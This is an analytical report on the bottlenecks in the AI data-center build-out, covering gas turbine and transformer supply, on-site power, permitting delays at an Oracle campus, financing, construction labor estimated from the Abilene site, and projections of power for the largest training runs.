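The $5 billion looks reasonable, if a little high. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each to supply 1.4 GW of IT power. That is about 1.5 GW of generators per gigawatt of IT power, enough to allow for cooling, losses and spare engines. Energy Central's *AI-Driven Demand for Gas Turbines Risks a New Energy Crunch* gives a Bloomberg estimate of nearly $2,800 per kilowatt for a new combined-cycle plant, the most efficient kind of gas plant. These plants use the exhaust heat of their gas turbines to drive a steam turbine. At that price, 1.5 GW would cost about $4.2 billion.

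The turbines are only about a fifth of that. The research firm Wood Mackenzie expects them to cost $600 per kilowatt in 2027, according to Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*. Paying double for the turbines would add about $0.9 billion per gigawatt of IT power, less than 2% of the total.

Opening sooner is worth much more. In August, Dylan Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that most computing capacity costs $10 to 15 billion per gigawatt a year to rent. Six months' rent would therefore be $5 to 7.5 billion per gigawatt, enough to pay for the whole power plant. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that an AI company could earn back the cost of the plant in 20 days, assuming that chips serving customers bring in $100 billion per gigawatt a year. Patel estimates that the leading labs use only about 40% of their capacity to serve customers, which would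 lengthen the payback to about 45 days, even if none of the revenue went toward the chips. The rental price is a safer basis for the calculation, and it also supports paying for the plant to open sooner.

### How many turbines the world can make

Dwarkesh Patel recalled a SemiAnalysis estimate that the three largest manufacturers could produce 60 GW of gas turbines a year, but that is closer to the output of the whole world. BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* expects the combined capacity of 26 manufacturers to rise by 35 GW, to 102 GW a year, by 2030. That puts their current capacity at about 67 GW a year. The largest three can make about 44 GW. The worldwide total includes the smaller turbines that many data centers use, so adding those to the 60 GW would count them twice.

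AI companies compete for these turbines with utilities and other customers around the world. Wood Mackenzie put worldwide orders at 110 GW in late 2025, well above a year's production. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported in July that GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. By October, GE Vernova expected to have at least 130 GW under contract at the end of the year, according to *KI-Stromhunger* (dpa-AFX, 2026). S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy expected 90 to 100 GW of orders and reservations by the end of its fiscal year. EUCI puts Siemens Energy's current production at 15 to 16 GW a year, so filling those orders and reservations would take about six years.

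If output at the three largest turbine makers rises steadily to about 72 GW in 2030, they will make roughly 245 GW from 2027 through 2030. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy have together already committed about 225 GW, not counting any orders at Mitsubishi. Some reservations will fall through, and Holbrook and colleagues see a resale market emerging for turbines from failed projects. But a new buyer who wants a large turbine before 2031 will probably have to take another customer's place in the queue. Paying more can therefore get one data center built sooner, but it delays another customer.

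Higher prices have led turbine makers to expand, though slowly. Wood Mackenzie expects prices in 2027 to be almost three times their 2019 level, a larger increase than in Dwarkesh Patel's thought experiment. BloombergNEF's figures show manufacturing capacity growing by about half. Expanding is also cheap. Electrical Contractor's *Meeting the Moment* reports that GE Vernova is spending $160 million to raise its output from about 50 large turbines a year to between 70 and 80.

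Turbine makers are cautious about expanding because they did so in the early 2000s for a surge in electricity demand that then collapsed, nearly bankrupting some of them. BloombergNEF warns of another glut if AI demand weakens or batteries become cheaper. A turbine factory takes decades to earn back its cost, so a promise to buy turbines for ten years might expand supply more than a high price for the next delivery.

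BloombergNEF finds that the tightest limits are now in the steps before final assembly, such as making large forgings, special alloys and turbine blades cast as single metal crystals. Makers of aircraft engines and weapons need some of the same parts. As with chips, output can't rise until the extra money reaches suppliers several steps up the supply chain.

### Smaller generators and solar power

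Developers can avoid the queue for large turbines by using generators that utilities rarely choose for continuous power. Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines that manufacturers have adapted to drive a generator. Industrial turbines are simpler and designed for use on the ground. Reciprocating engines work like those in cars and ships. Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, gave these figures for December 2025:

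| Generator | Size of one unit | Cost per kilowatt | Wait for delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months |
| Reciprocating engine | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months |

Crews can install an aeroderivative turbine in two to four weeks, but the larger reciprocating engines can take up to ten months. At its first Memphis data center, xAI avoided the wait for delivery by renting turbines and truck-mounted engines. Other developers can do the same only while rental companies have equipment available.

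Engines probably have the most room to grow. They run at lower temperatures than turbines, so they need much less of the scarce alloys, and many more companies make them. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers, across all generator types, that have orders of several hundred megawatts or more for off-grid data centers, up from 12 a year earlier. But engines need a lot of maintenance. Pandey and colleagues calculate that a 2 GW plant would need about 500 engines and more than 2,000 service visits a year.

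Fuel cells produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Their main supplier, Bloom Energy, can expand production quickly, according to Patel of SemiAnalysis. He estimated that on-site power could cost up to $3,500 per kilowatt and still add only a few cents to the hourly cost of a chip.

Solar panels are not in short supply, since China makes about 1,000 GW of them a year. But a data center that relied on solar alone would need 4 to 7 GW of panels for each gigawatt it uses, plus enough batteries to last through the night. Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author estimate that the panels could cover 20,000 acres, or about 6,000 if they didn't turn to follow the sun.

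It is hard to say how much these sources could supply together. In March, Patel said that data centers had ordered hundreds of gigawatts of gas generators and expected them to supply that much by the end of the decade. In September, Holbrook and colleagues counted 75 GW of firm orders for on-site AI power, including about 20 GW from the second quarter alone. The September count is a better guide because it includes only firm orders.

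### Can on-site power supply half of new capacity?

Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site generation to power "well over half of new US datacenters" from 2028. If annual US additions grow by the same percentage each year between SemiAnalysis's forecasts of 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030, they reach 42 GW in 2028 and 59 GW in 2029. Powering half of those two years' additions on site, about 51 GW, would take about 76 GW of generators at 1.5 GW per gigawatt of data-center capacity. That is almost exactly the amount in firm orders so far. If the on-site share reached 60% in 2029, data centers would need about 53 GW of generators that year, in line with SemiAnalysis's forecast of a market above 50 GW a year.

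The orders therefore make the forecast credible through 2029 if nearly all of the equipment arrives on time and goes to US sites. Little of this equipment is operating yet. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to power about 3 GW of US IT capacity by the end of 2026. That total would have to more than triple in 2027 and again in 2028 for on-site plants to supply half of the 2028 additions. If it only doubled each year, it would reach 12 GW at the end of 2028.

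Other counts also show strong demand, but they don't measure how much on-site power is running. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, found that AI labs had signed leases for more than 10 GW of on-site power. Latitude Media's *Behind the meter generation is picking up traction* puts on-site power at a third of the data-center power market. That share must include planned projects, because 3 GW is at most a seventh of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the US to add in 2026.

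Many on-site plants are also meant to be temporary. A developer runs the data center on on-site generators until the utility can connect it, then keeps them as backup or moves them to another site, where they could start another data center. But each connected site adds to demand on a grid with little accredited capacity to spare, so temporary on-site power only postpones part of the grid problem.

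### Transformers and switchgear

An off-grid data center doesn't need a utility's new power lines, but it still needs transformers to change the voltage and switchgear to control and protect its circuits. In June 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues found that most critical electrical equipment took more than a year to arrive. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric had sold out their main product lines for three to four years. The bushing for a transformer's voltage-adjusting device, a small part, took three to five years to arrive and could delay the whole transformer.

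If every developer orders transformers three years ahead, data centers can open on schedule, so these waits don't directly limit how much capacity can open in a year. The limit is then how many transformers the factories make. Published data mostly cover waiting times rather than output, so they don't provide a ceiling in gigawatts. Long waits do the most harm when demand exceeds earlier plans. In an example from Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author, hyperscalers that plan for spending to grow 30% a year for five years but end up wanting 40% would be about 20 GW short in 2030.

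New factories will help late in the decade, since manufacturers take two to three years to expand. A Hitachi Energy plant announced in September 2025 won't open until 2028, and an expansion that starts in late 2026 will probably add nothing before late 2028. Buying an existing supplier is faster but doesn't add output. GE Vernova agreed in October to pay $9 billion for Trench Group, a maker of high-voltage equipment, and the deal should close in late 2027.

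Prepayment mainly changes who gets the equipment first. Buyers of on-site power systems now commonly pay 10 to 15% in advance to hold a place in the queue, and developers with less money fall behind. Large companies also order transformers and switchgear while still planning a site. If a company cancels its order, the manufacturer gives its place to the next customer, so the equipment still reaches a data center.

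Imports speed up the US build-out but make it more exposed to trade restrictions. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that Chinese manufacturers are relieving shortages of the most advanced equipment, although few US buyers admit to using these suppliers. Some hyperscalers buy directly, and others go through US brokers. SemiAnalysis thinks xAI probably uses transformers or circuit breakers from the Chinese company Sieyuan.

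The price of this equipment is even less of an obstacle than the price of turbines. GE Vernova earns about $300 million per gigawatt from the data centers it supplies, or about half a percent of what the data centers cost, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). Its data-center orders for electrical equipment passed $5 billion by July 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. At $300 million per gigawatt, those orders would supply about 17 GW, though the company hopes to sell more equipment to each site.

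### The Oracle campus in New Mexico

Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure are planning a 1.3 GW campus for OpenAI in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, which was due to generate its own power from gas. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects the first power in 2029. Oracle could pay for different generators, but it couldn't speed up approval of the gas pipeline by spending more.

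Under US rules, a gas-turbine plant like this one needs a full air-permit review if it could emit 250 tons or more of nitrogen oxides a year, and that review can add years. The developers split the power supply into two plants and asked for permit limits of 248.9 and 249.97 tons. State regulators found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 public comments, the regulators ordered a hearing and postponed their decision from April to July.

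Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April and switched to Bloom Energy fuel cells, which it expected to emit only about 37 tons. The fuel cells still needed a new pipeline to supply 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, which is enough to generate about 2.4 GW at 50% efficiency and far too much to deliver conveniently by truck.

The pipeline company, Transwestern, had agreed to start deliveries on August 15, 2026. In March, New Mexico's land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In April, FERC staff objected because the state's historic preservation office hadn't approved the project. Transwestern did not get that approval by the May deadline, so FERC opened a full review and asked for a route that avoided state land. Transwestern replied that no such route was workable.

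At Patel's rental prices, a two-year delay to 1.3 GW would cost Oracle $26 billion to $39 billion in revenue. The power plant would cost about $6.5 billion, so Oracle had a strong reason to pay for a faster source of power. The actual loss should be smaller, because Oracle can install the chips elsewhere.

Choosing a different state can speed up a project more than paying a higher price. xAI built its Colossus 2 data center in Tennessee but put the power plant just across the border in Mississippi. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit, then approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant in March 2026. Opponents are challenging the temporary exemption in federal court. Texas also issues permits relatively quickly and has many gas pipelines, which helps explain why SemiAnalysis expects it to have more on-site power than any other state.

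### Paying for the build-out

Small developers can run out of money long before the industry as a whole does. Holbrook and colleagues describe a circular problem in which lenders want a long-term contract with a reliable customer, the customer wants a credible opening date, and the developer needs a loan to order the equipment that would make the date credible. Companies such as VoltaGrid help by building the power plant themselves and selling electricity under long contracts. Grid connections have also become expensive. According to the property firm JLL, quoted in Latitude Media, utilities require application deposits of millions of dollars and payment for 85% of the requested power, even if the data center doesn't use it.

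The larger test is whether anyone can finance the gigawatts that SemiAnalysis forecasts. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the 70 GW that Patel expects worldwide in 2028 would cost $3.5 trillion. Early in the August interview he put that year's capital spending at "more than $2 trillion", but later he said $3 to 4 trillion. His figures imply very different costs per gigawatt:

| Period | Capacity added | Capital spending | Spending per gigawatt |
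|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 GW | just over $1 trillion | about $35 billion |
| 2027 | 50 GW | about $2 trillion | about $40 billion |
| 2028, first figure | 70 GW | over $2 trillion | over $29 billion |
| 2028, later figure | 70 GW | $3–4 trillion | $43–57 billion |
| 2024–2029 | about 270 GW | about $11 trillion | about $41 billion |

The last row adds Patel's annual figures to roughly 25 GW for 2024 and 2025, which is consistent with Epoch AI's data on chip sales.

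The first figure for 2028 is best read as a loose minimum. If the industry spends $11 trillion from 2024 through 2029, including about $3 trillion in 2026 and 2027 combined, more than $7 trillion is left for 2028 and 2029, which fits the later figure of $3 to 4 trillion a year.

The two figures may also cover different things. The first may include only computing equipment, which accounts for over $2.5 trillion of the later estimate. Buildings, power plants and suppliers' factories add another $1 to 2 trillion. Companies have to pay for much of this in advance, so in 2028 they would be buying chips for that year, buildings for 2029 and power plants for 2030, with each year requiring more gigawatts than the last.

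Even Patel's later estimate of $2.5 trillion may be too low. It works out to about $36 billion per gigawatt for 70 GW, but his own price for computing equipment is $40 to 50 billion per gigawatt, or $2.8 to 3.5 trillion in total. Companies that design their own chips avoid Nvidia's profit margin, which could explain some of the difference.

Hyperscalers can no longer pay for this growth from their own businesses alone. Patel said they had funded more than half of the computing capacity so far, but most now spend all the cash they generate and borrow more. Epoch AI's cash-flow projection of June 2026 is consistent with this. SemiAnalysis expects about $6 trillion of the $11 trillion to come from cash and $5 trillion from debt.

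Borrowing on that scale could raise interest rates. Patel guessed that Meta, which had recently borrowed at 5 to 6%, would be willing to pay 8%. If a company borrowed the full $65 billion for a gigawatt, an extra 2.5 percentage points would cost it about $1.6 billion a year. Doubling the cost of the power plant would add a one-time $5 billion, or about $0.7 billion in the first year if the company borrowed it at 8% and repaid it evenly over 15 years. A company with good credit can therefore afford to pay much more for power, but it is more sensitive to interest rates.

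If lenders refused to lend the $5 trillion, the remaining $6 trillion would pay for about 147 GW at the same cost per gigawatt. Subtracting the capacity added in 2024 and 2025 leaves about 30 GW a year from 2026 through 2029. Annual additions would stay at the 2026 level instead of tripling by 2029.

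## The limit from construction labor

Every data center also needs thousands of electricians, pipefitters and other workers on site for a year or more. Figures from OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, suggest that building a gigawatt of IT power takes about 12,000 people working for a year. At that rate, the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2026 would need about 250,000 workers, and 84 GW in 2030 about a million. The country has more than 8 million construction workers but only about 800,000 electricians, so electricians are likely to run short first.

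### How many people built Abilene

The best-known labor estimate comes from the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on the AI buildout, which puts the workforce at Abilene, a 1.2 GW site, at over 5,000 people. That scales up to 417,000 people for 100 GW. When Patel's interviewer repeated the 5,000 figure in March 2026, he wasn't sure whether it was the usual number or the peak.

The 5,000 seems to have started as a forecast of the peak, and it was too low. In March 2025, the site's developer, Crusoe (2025), had about 2,000 people there each day and expected nearly 5,000 after an expansion. Converge Digest described that number as the peak. The workforce passed it within six months:

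| Date | Workers at Abilene |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | over 1,000 |
| March 2025 | about 2,000 a day |
| September 2025 | more than 6,400 a day |
| About November 2025 | 7,000 a day |
| June 2026 | "up to 9,000" |

The January figure is Crusoe's, as reported by Advisor Perspectives (2025). The September figure is from Oracle (2025), which rents the site, and the November figure is from w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*. The last figure, from Oracle's Souders (2026) in *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*, may count everyone who had ever worked there. The peak number of workers on site at one time was probably between 7,000 and 9,000.

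Total hours are a better guide than any single headcount. Souders reports nearly 20 million worker-hours by June 2026. Adding up the daily headcounts over the same two years gives about 8,000 worker-years, or an average of only about 4,000 people on site. The average worker therefore put in about 2,500 hours a year, or 48 hours a week. That is believable, since an electrician at the site says in *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs* (Chow 2026) that he worked 60-hour weeks.

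The campus was still under construction in June, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two buildings began operating around November 1. If 6,000 people worked there for another four months, the total is about 10,000 worker-years. Epoch AI puts the finished campus at 824 MW of IT power (the 1.2 GW is its total power capacity), so each gigawatt of IT power took about 12,000 worker-years.

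### From one campus to the whole country

The essay's estimate leaves out time. A crew that spends two years on one site can't work on another, so the national workforce depends on how long each project lasts:

Workers needed = gigawatts completed per year × average workers per gigawatt × years on site

Abilene averaged about 5,000 workers per gigawatt of IT power over 2.4 years. The table applies that average to three rates of construction.

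| US additions | One year on site | Two years on site | 2.4 years, as at Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GW a year | 100,000 | 200,000 | 240,000 |
| 50 GW a year | 250,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| 84 GW a year | 420,000 | 840,000 | 1.0 million |

At Abilene's rate, the essay's 100 GW would need 1.2 million people if developers built it in one year, or 240,000 if they spread the work over five. The table's first column assumes that the same crew finishes in one year, using less than half the labor per gigawatt. Doubling the crew to get the same speed would save no labor. If SemiAnalysis's 84 GW is facility power, the table's last figure falls to about 800,000.

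Abilene may have needed more labor than later sites will. Oracle expects about 4,000 construction jobs at its New Mexico campus and 5,000 in Shackelford County, Texas (Pitcock, 2026, *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*). That is 3,100 to 3,600 jobs per gigawatt of IT power, less than half of Abilene's peak per gigawatt. If these forecasts are for peak employment, and the workforce rises and falls as it did at Abilene, the two campuses would need 4,000 to 5,000 worker-years per gigawatt, close to the one-year column. But the early forecast for Abilene was at least 30% too low, and these forecasts may also be too low.

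### Electricians and other trades

Even a million workers would be only about 12% of the 8.3 million people in US construction. The problem is that data centers need an unusual mix of skills. Abilene's electrical contractor, Rosendin, had about 1,800 workers there at its peak, according to Bernstein (2026), in *Crusoe Energy’s West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration*. That is 20 to 26% of the site's peak workforce. Not all of them are fully trained electricians, but at the same share a gigawatt would take 2,400 to 3,100 electrical workers for a year:

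- 20 GW a year: 48,000–62,000, or 6–8% of the country's electricians
- 50 GW a year: 120,000–155,000, or 15–19%
- 84 GW a year: 200,000–260,000, or 25–33%

Going from 21 to 84 GW in four years would require roughly 40,000 to 50,000 more of these workers every year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of electricians will grow 9% from 2024 to 2034, or about 7,000 a year. Shale Magazine reports that the bureau also expects 81,000 openings a year, but most of those are to replace people who retire or change occupation. Nearly all the extra electricians would have to come from other construction work.

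Training can't fill the gap quickly. A full apprenticeship takes four years, so someone who starts in late 2026 will finish in late 2030, though apprentices do useful work before they qualify. PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy* says that apprenticeship programs graduate only a small fraction of the 80,000 electricians needed each year. Across all the major skilled trades, about 150,000 people entered through apprenticeships in 2025, while employers advertised nearly 600,000 jobs, according to Fortune (2026). The difference between those two numbers is larger than the actual shortage, because many openings go to people who already work in the trade.

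Power plants, transmission lines and factories need many of the same workers as data centers do. The bureau expects about 10,700 openings a year for power-line workers alone. Building the power supply for a data center can take more labor than building the data center itself. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay estimates that a solar farm able to run a 1 GW data center could need 30,000 installers if the panels turn to follow the sun, and a few thousand if they don't. Chip factories also need these workers, and contractors find it hardest to hire in the regions around them.

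### Where the figure of 439,000 comes from

Articles about data centers often cite a shortage of 439,000 construction workers. Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), a trade association, published that number in January 2025. It is the projected number of net new workers that all US construction, including homes, roads and offices, would need that year, according to Construction Executive's *Construction Industry Must Attract 439,000 Workers in 2025* (2025). It isn't a count of unfilled jobs at data centers. ABC's economists took forecasts of construction spending, assumed about 3,550 jobs for each additional $1 billion, and adjusted for job openings, unemployment and expected departures.

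The figure is also out of date. ABC now estimates that the industry needs 349,000 new workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027, according to Construction Executive's *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds* (2026). A year earlier, it expected the 2026 need to be 499,000. The estimates for 2023 and 2024 were above half a million, according to Construction Dive's *Construction’s new worker demand drops to 350,000 in 2026*. The need fell during the AI boom because spending on other construction was weak, and most of the 2026 need comes from retirements.

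ABC's ratio of jobs to spending doesn't suit data centers either, because much of a data center's budget goes to equipment that arrives already built. If the building, cooling and electrical equipment cost about $15 billion per gigawatt, Abilene's labor works out to roughly 800 worker-years per $1 billion, less than a quarter of ABC's ratio.

### Is labor already slowing construction?

Wages show that electricians are scarce near the largest sites. An Abilene electrical firm pays about $20 an hour, while data centers offer $35 plus overtime and living expenses, according to TechSpot's *AI data centers are delaying Texas housing projects by hiring away electricians*. In November 2026, a local master electrician told CNBC that data centers paid at least three times what he could. He knew of a company that had lost 42 workers in one day, according to Under30CEO's *Construction Labor Shortage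 Deepens as Data Centers Outbid Locals*. Bisnow reports that electricians' pay can rise by as much as 25% in a single quarter in areas where several campuses are being built at once.

So far, the clearest delays are to projects other than data centers. In KSAT's *Data center boom strains Texas homebuilders’ need for electricians* (2026), a homebuilder in Abilene said his houses take two months longer to build than before the data centers came. His electrical contractor had lost two lead workers and several helpers to a data center.

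Evidence that labor delays the data centers themselves is much weaker. Crusoe first expected to finish Abilene's second phase in mid-2026, then moved the date to the end of the year in a press release that gives no reason (Crusoe 2026). Chow describes complaints of rushed, understaffed work at a neighboring Stargate site, but those complaints don't explain the change of date. PwC says that in some regions it takes six months to get a qualified crew on site, which could delay a project if the developer hires late.

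More than 60% of data-center providers have trouble finding qualified candidates, according to ThinkSet, a consultancy's magazine, though that figure may include jobs operating finished data centers, not just building them. Developers surveyed by the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend named power as their biggest challenge, followed by design changes. Tom's Hardware reports that a growing number of executives and analysts see skilled labor as a second bottleneck after power.

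The shortage could get worse quickly as sites grow. The research firm Chmura tested whether one local labor market could supply a project that needed 750 workers at its peak, about a tenth of Abilene's peak workforce. Under ordinary demand, only structural steel workers and mechanical insulators were scarce, but the project's peak also put heavy pressure on electricians, pipefitters, sheet-metal workers and several other trades.

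### Higher pay and travelling crews

Patel of SemiAnalysis called labor "a humongous constraint" in the March interview, but he didn't think it was the main one. He expected electricians' wages to double or triple again and draw many new people into the trade.

AI companies can afford to raise construction wages. At $35 an hour, with time and a half for overtime, the 12,000 worker-years needed for a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion. Doubling everyone's pay would add less than 2% to the gigawatt's total cost of $60–70 billion. At $10–15 billion a year in rent, the company would earn that back by opening about five weeks sooner. But as with gas turbines, paying more mostly affects which buyers get the existing supply. Higher wages can bring back people who left the trade and attract workers from related industries, and Bisnow reports that many oil and gas contractors have already moved to data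 centers. ThinkSet puts the average number of unemployed construction workers in 2025 at about 481,000, but few of them are likely to be electricians who can start immediately.

Bringing in workers from other states solves local labor shortages but doesn't add to the national supply. Rosendin's workers in West Texas come from 37 states. At Oracle's New Mexico campus, fewer than 700 of the 2,700 workers in July 2026 lived in the state (Pitcock, 2026, *Project Jupiter*). Patel expects developers to bring crews to remote places for 3 to 12 months and put them in temporary housing. That can be hard on the host town. *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt and McAfee, 2026) links Abilene's housing crisis to the data centers. Texas has also made it easier for electricians from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to transfer their licenses.

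Immigration would add workers, and Patel expects the United States to recruit highly skilled electricians from Europe. ABC wants a new visa program for construction workers. But immigration policy has become more restrictive, and ABC says arrivals of undocumented workers fell sharply in 2025. Employers are paying for more training instead. Meta is spending $115 million on a program with ABC that trains people on data-center sites, enough to pay for about 1,200 worker-years at Abilene's wages.

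### Building more in factories

The most promising way to reduce labor on site is to assemble more of the data center in factories. Today crews wire racks and connect pipes one by one. Patel expects suppliers to ship whole units, such as a two-megawatt block of power equipment, a complete cooling system or a row of servers with its cables already attached. He thinks much of this work will go to factories in Asia, which would reduce the number of American electricians and plumbers needed overall, as well as on site.

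The Abilene project already used this method. Rosendin made 60% of the electrical infrastructure through a subsidiary in McKinney, Texas, and its president says this greatly reduced the labor needed on site, though the company hasn't published the hours saved. The estimate of 12,000 worker-years per gigawatt therefore already includes part of the benefit, and it leaves out the factory workers. Since electrical workers were at most about a quarter of Abilene's workforce, halving their site hours would cut total on-site labor by only 10 to 13%. Larger savings would require building cooling and structural sections in factories too.

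Denser computing equipment could help as much. Each of Abilene's first eight buildings has 103 MW of IT capacity, while Crusoe plans 336 MW for each of the two it is building next door for Microsoft. If the new buildings are less than three times as large, they will need less concrete, steel and roofing per gigawatt. The reduction in wiring and pipes will be smaller, because crews still have to install enough to deliver the same power and remove the same heat.

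There appears to be no published estimate of the national limit from labor in gigawatts, but the Abilene figures allow a rough one. If data centers could employ 10% of US electricians, they could complete 26 to 33 GW of IT power a year. At 20%, they could complete 52 to 67 GW a year, which is still below SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2030 if that forecast measures IT power. Cutting the electrical labor per gigawatt by a third would raise the 20% estimate to 77 to 100 GW a year.

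## From total capacity to the largest training run

Developers divide their computers among many jobs, so the largest training run of 2030 will use only a small part of the world's AI capacity. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI co-wrote, projected that this run would draw 4 to 16 GW. If the world builds as much capacity as Dylan Patel expects, a leading developer could do such a run on about a tenth of its computers. If the world builds only what the IEA expects, the developer would need at least a sixth.

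### The projection of 4 to 16 GW

The projection starts from the largest training runs of early 2025, which drew about 100 MW at their peak, including cooling. xAI trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 H100s at a Memphis site with about 150 MW of peak power. Two years earlier, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 22 MW.

The power needed for the largest runs had grown 2.2-fold a year since 2018, while their training compute had grown 4.2-fold. Power grew more slowly because chips became more efficient and runs lasted longer. The relationship is:

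Growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

With rounded past rates, this is 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26), or about 2.3, close to the measured growth. For the years to 2030, Epoch AI and EPRI assumed:

- Training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9.
- Efficiency improves by 33 to 52% a year. The lower figure averages two past trends, 26% for a broad set of chips and 40% for the most widely used AI chips. The higher one adds a doubling over five years from the switch to 8-bit numbers.
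- Runs lengthen by 10 to 20% a year, down from 26 to 50%.

With the middle values of these ranges, power grows by a factor of 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15), or about 2.6, each year. In a simulation that varied all three inputs, 80% of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9. At those rates, 100 MW grows to between 4 and 16 GW in slightly less than five years, or to about 9 GW at the middle rate. The same calculation gives 1 to 2 GW by 2028.

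The middle rate exceeds the historical 2.2 mainly because of run length. Many recent runs took about 100 days, and the longest known run for a recent large model took 180. Earlier research cited by EPRI found that a run shouldn't last more than 14 or 15 months, because a competitor could start later with better chips and methods and finish at the same time. Developers also want to release new models every few months. If run length grew 15% a year, runs would last about 200 days by 2030.

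If runs stop getting much longer, developers may accept slower growth in compute rather than build larger clusters to compensate. If power keeps growing 2.2-fold a year while efficiency and run length grow at the middle rates, compute grows 3.6-fold a year. The largest run of 2030 is then about half as big as it would be at 4.2-fold. Epoch AI also warned that it hadn't modeled whether anyone could supply the power, especially at the upper end.

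The white paper's projection of total US capacity is already out of date. It assumed 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States, and several methods of extending that to 2030:

| Method | Growth per year | US AI capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Recent growth in Nvidia chips, adjusted for efficiency | 64% | 60 GW |
| Rapid growth in chip production | 70% | 70 GW |
| Hyperscalers' spending keeps growing at its 2025 rate | 40% | 50 GW |
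| Spending grows as Bloomberg Intelligence expected | 5% | 30 GW |

The growth rates in the last two rows apply to spending. From these estimates, Epoch AI and EPRI concluded that the US could have over 50 GW by 2030. The country probably had about 33 GW in late 2026, so it may well pass 50 GW in 2027 or 2028. This underestimate doesn't affect the range of 4 to 16 GW for the largest run, which came from trends in individual runs, but a run of that size would take a smaller share of US capacity than the white paper implied.

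### How much capacity one developer has

The size of the largest run can also be worked out from total capacity:

Power for one run = world capacity × one developer's share × the share given to one run

Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August that OpenAI had started 2026 with 2 GW and Anthropic with slightly less, and that both would end the year above 5 GW. He expected the two companies to take 40 to 50% of the 50 GW that the world would add in 2027. That is 20 to 25 GW, or 10 to 12.5 GW each if they split it evenly. Starting from 5 to 6 GW at the end of 2026, each would then have about 15 to 18 GW at the end of 2027.

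OpenAI's spending supports the 2026 figure. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 amount. If its capacity rose steadily from 2 GW to between 5 and 6 GW, it averaged 3.5 to 4 GW over the year. At Patel's rental price of $10 to 15 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $35 to 60 billion.

The power available to one run in late 2027 then depends on how much of its capacity the developer is willing to commit:

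| Developer's capacity | 10% to one run | 25% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 GW | 1.5 GW | 3.8 GW | 6.0 GW |
| 18 GW | 1.8 GW | 4.5 GW | 7.2 GW |

Even the 10% column matches the white paper's 1 to 2 GW for 2028. These figures are probably IT power, so facility power would be about 25% higher. The figures in the 40% column are harder to reach than they look, because Patel counts the computers Amazon uses to serve Anthropic's models to Amazon's customers as Anthropic's capacity, and Anthropic can't necessarily use those for training.

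A run in early 2030 depends on what opens by the end of 2029. Patel's additions bring the world to about 275 GW by then, starting from Epoch AI's 30 GW at the end of 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep taking half of each year's additions, each will have about 58 GW, or 21% of the total. The IEA's slower pace would bring the world to only about 115 GW. With a 20% share in both cases:

| World AI capacity, end of 2029 | One developer | 10% to one run | 25% | 40% |
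|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA's pace, 115 GW | 23 GW | 2.3 GW | 5.8 GW | 9.2 GW |
| Patel's forecast, 275 GW | 55 GW | 5.5 GW | 14 GW | 22 GW |

The 20% share could change. Epoch AI estimated that the five leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so they could still grow a lot by outbidding others. Patel's interviewer suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might reach 100 GW combined by the end of 2028, which Patel called very aggressive. He thought the two companies would have to pay $25–50 billion per gigawatt a year, several times the usual price, because Google, Meta and Amazon also have uses for their own computers.

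Epoch AI concluded in an August case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the frontier.

### Training, experiments and serving users

Developers use their computers to train models, to run experiments that improve future models, and to serve users, which is called *inference*. The available figures measure different things, and Facebook's may date from before the company began training very large language models:

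| Company and period | Experiments | Training | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, about 2019–2021 (energy) | not separated | 40% | 60% |
| Facebook, 2022 paper (power) | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| OpenAI, 2024 (spending) | 17% | 52% | 31% |
| Anthropic, 2025 (spending) | in the 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Leading developers, 2026, Patel's estimate | 50% | 10% | 40% |

The first two rows come from the white paper. The OpenAI row is based on press reports cited by Epoch AI, which put the company's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research and $1.8 billion for inference. The Anthropic row uses Epoch AI's figures of $4.1 billion for training and research and $2.7 billion for inference.

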